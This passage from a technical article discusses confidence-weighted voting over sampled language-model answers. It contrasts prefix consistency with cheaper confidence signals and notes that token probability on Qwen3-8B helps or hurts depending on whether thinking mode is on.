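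Prefix consistency generates new evidence for its weights, whereas Althoubi's null result came from signals that required no extra generation. Most signals of that kind in the May paper were also poor at separating right samples from wrong ones on hard questions. Prefix consistency rewrites the end of a chain to get a second answer for comparison, and an 8-to-1 difference in weight can overturn many leads. Nobody has yet tested it on the 280 combinations, so it is unknown how much of its advantage would remain with eight samples.

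A weight that helps one model can also hurt another. When Althoubi fitted the combined score to Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer's tokens counted in favour of an answer with thinking switched off and against it with thinking switched on. A reasoning model's chain may already have committed it to an answer, right or wrong, before it writes that answer, so the probability mostly measures the commitment. Anyone weighting votes by confidence therefore has to check first, on questions with known answers and with the same model in the same mode, that the more confident samples are right more often.
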